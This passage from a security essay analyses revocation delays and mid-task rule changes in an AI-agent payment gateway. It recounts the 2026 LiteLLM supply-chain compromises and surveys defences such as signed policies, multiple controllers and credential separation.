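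An engine can also fail by returning a wrong answer. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond successfully. In October, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases. The invoice gateway should therefore treat a malformed reply as no reply. It can't distinguish a well-formed refusal based on bad data from a valid one, so someone should investigate if refusals suddenly increase.

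### How long a revoked permission survives

A gateway that remembers approvals can keep working when the engine is down, but it may also act on an approval that the company has withdrawn. Let *T* be the time for which the gateway keeps an approval, and *d* the time a revocation takes to reach the engine. The gateway might fetch a fresh approval just before the revocation arrives, so the permission can survive for up to

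*d* + *T*

after someone revokes it. With *d* = 30 seconds and *T* = 15 minutes, that is 15.5 minutes. If revocations come at random moments between renewals, the average is *d* + *T*/2, or 8 minutes. A second cache in front of the first, also with a 15-minute lifetime, raises the maximum to 30.5 minutes.

A shorter *T* makes revocation faster, but the gateway runs out of valid approvals sooner in an outage. The company can avoid part of this trade-off by setting how often the gateway renews its approvals separately from how long it may use them. Suppose the gateway renews them every minute but may use them for three hours if renewal fails. A revoked permission then normally stays in effect for at most 1.5 minutes, but can last three hours during an outage. This setting would have covered Google's longest regional recovery, at 2 hours 40 minutes, but not Amazon's 14.5 hours.

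An attacker who can block the renewal messages can simulate an outage and use a revoked permission for up to three hours. If the gateway keeps the running total itself, the daily limit still applies, and the attacker could take at most $5,000, or $10,000 if the three hours include midnight.

### Rules that change halfway through a task

The rules can change while an agent is working on a task, so the gateway has to check each payment against the newest vendor list. This can stop a task halfway. Suppose the orchestrator emails a supplier at 9:05 that payment is on its way, and the finance department removes the supplier from the list at 9:10. The gateway then refuses a payment that the orchestrator has already promised.

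Refusing the payment is still the better choice, because a wrong payment is harder to correct than a wrong email. The gateway should then pass the task to a person, along with a record of the steps already taken. The company can reduce such conflicts by making the payment before sending the email, so that no one has been promised a payment that the gateway then refuses.

Human approvals need the same treatment. If the finance director approved a $4,800 payment at 9:05, that approval should satisfy only the rule about large payments. The gateway still has to check the vendor list and the daily total when it sends the money. Otherwise, it would act on a check that was valid only when the work began, as the first Enactor did.

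### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

An AI gateway connects a company's applications to models from many providers through one interface. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many teams run themselves, as holding the most valuable keys in an AI system. It combines access to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with budgets and logs. An attacker who controls such a gateway can use all those accounts and read or change the text passing between the applications and the models.

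In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python software. They got the token through Trivy, a compromised security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. They were online for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the credentials may have come from over 2,500 organisations.

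The next problem was in LiteLLM's access check, which inserted the caller's key into a database command instead of passing it separately, so a caller could send a command in place of a key. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers used this flaw within days of its disclosure in April to reach tables of sensitive information. Many operators also left their gateways open. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, in which nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

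The second malicious release came in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's own account of what happened:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The team removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key.
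2. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there needed access to GitHub, where LiteLLM stores its code, and the platform held a token with the full authority of the organisation's owner.
3. With this token, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the code but couldn't get the change approved. The owner's token allowed them to disable the restriction.
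5. A release normally required approval from a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start it and the other to approve it.

LiteLLM's official system then built, signed and published the malicious version on 21 October. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours. It stole passwords and cloud credentials, as well as the providers' keys from the gateway's database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate that the version was downloaded 49,000 times. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October,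 and the number of downloads doesn't establish how many companies lost money or data.

The exposed master key had worked for 136 days because nobody had revoked its permissions, not because of a cache. The formula for *d* + *T* doesn't cover this delay, since it only counts time after a revocation.

### Defences against a compromised controller

Many designs exclude compromise of the controller. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (Su and Goudarzi, 2026) assumes a trusted control plane and doesn't try to protect against one that an attacker fully controls. The paper states that if the control plane is compromised, "our guarantees degrade accordingly". The argument for a guarantee in the invoice system also depends on a trusted control plane.

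No one should be able to both edit the vendor list and install software on the gateway, because separating these permissions can make takeover harder. At LiteLLM, the owner's account could override any such separation, and an experimental platform held a token for it. The company therefore needs to keep any account with that power away from its agents and automated jobs.

Requiring two people for each change helps only if an attacker can't steal both identities in the same way. LiteLLM's attacker got both engineers' tokens from the project's automated jobs. Approval from a physical device would have been harder to fake, although Wang notes that the owner's token could have removed that requirement too. The team had relaxed it to publish urgent fixes faster. A company should expect the same pressure and plan how to handle emergencies without dropping the second check.

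With signed policies, the finance department signs each version of the rules with a key that the policy server doesn't have, and the gateway rejects anything without a valid signature. An attacker on the policy server can delay new rules but not write them. The limit on how long the gateway may use old rules also limits that delay. But a signature confirms only who approved a file. Google's policy with blank fields could have had a valid signature, and LiteLLM's October release came from the official pipeline, which the project had rebuilt after the March attack, when it also began signing its software images.

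Running several controllers protects against breakdowns and, if they must agree, against the takeover of one. Suppose each controller works 99% of the time and they fail independently:

| Approval required from | Share of time available | Controllers an attacker must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99.99% | 1 |
| Both of two | 98.01% | 2 |
| Any two of three | 99.97% | 2 |

The figures that appear to favor two out of three assume that controllers fail independently. Google's regional copies ran the same code and received the same bad policy, so they failed together. Amazon's three Enactors ran at separate sites but still interfered with each other. A flaw like the one in LiteLLM's key check would expose every controller running the same software.

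Partitioning by region limits how far an attack or a bad rule can spread, provided that each region has its own credentials and can work without the others. However, it conflicts with fast revocation, since a removed vendor should be removed from every region at once. The company could send removals immediately and roll out all other changes in stages. To avoid removing the whole vendor list by mistake, it could limit how many vendors one update may remove unless a person confirms it. AWS is adding a comparable limit on how much capacity a load balancer can take out of service after failed health checks.

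The company also has to decide how quickly to install new versions of the gateway. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. It recommends pinning an exact version and waiting, for example three days, before accepting a new one. That delay would have avoided both malicious releases, but it would also have delayed the fix for the April flaw, which attackers exploited within days. Security fixes therefore need a faster route with a separate review.

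Finally, the company can limit the credentials each gateway holds. It can keep the bank credential in the payment gateway and the AI model keys in a separate model gateway, since neither gateway needs the other's credentials. It can also have each AI provider enforce a spending limit on each of its keys, and have the bank enforce a payment limit. These limits still apply if an attacker controls a gateway, as long as the gateway's credentials can't be used to change them.
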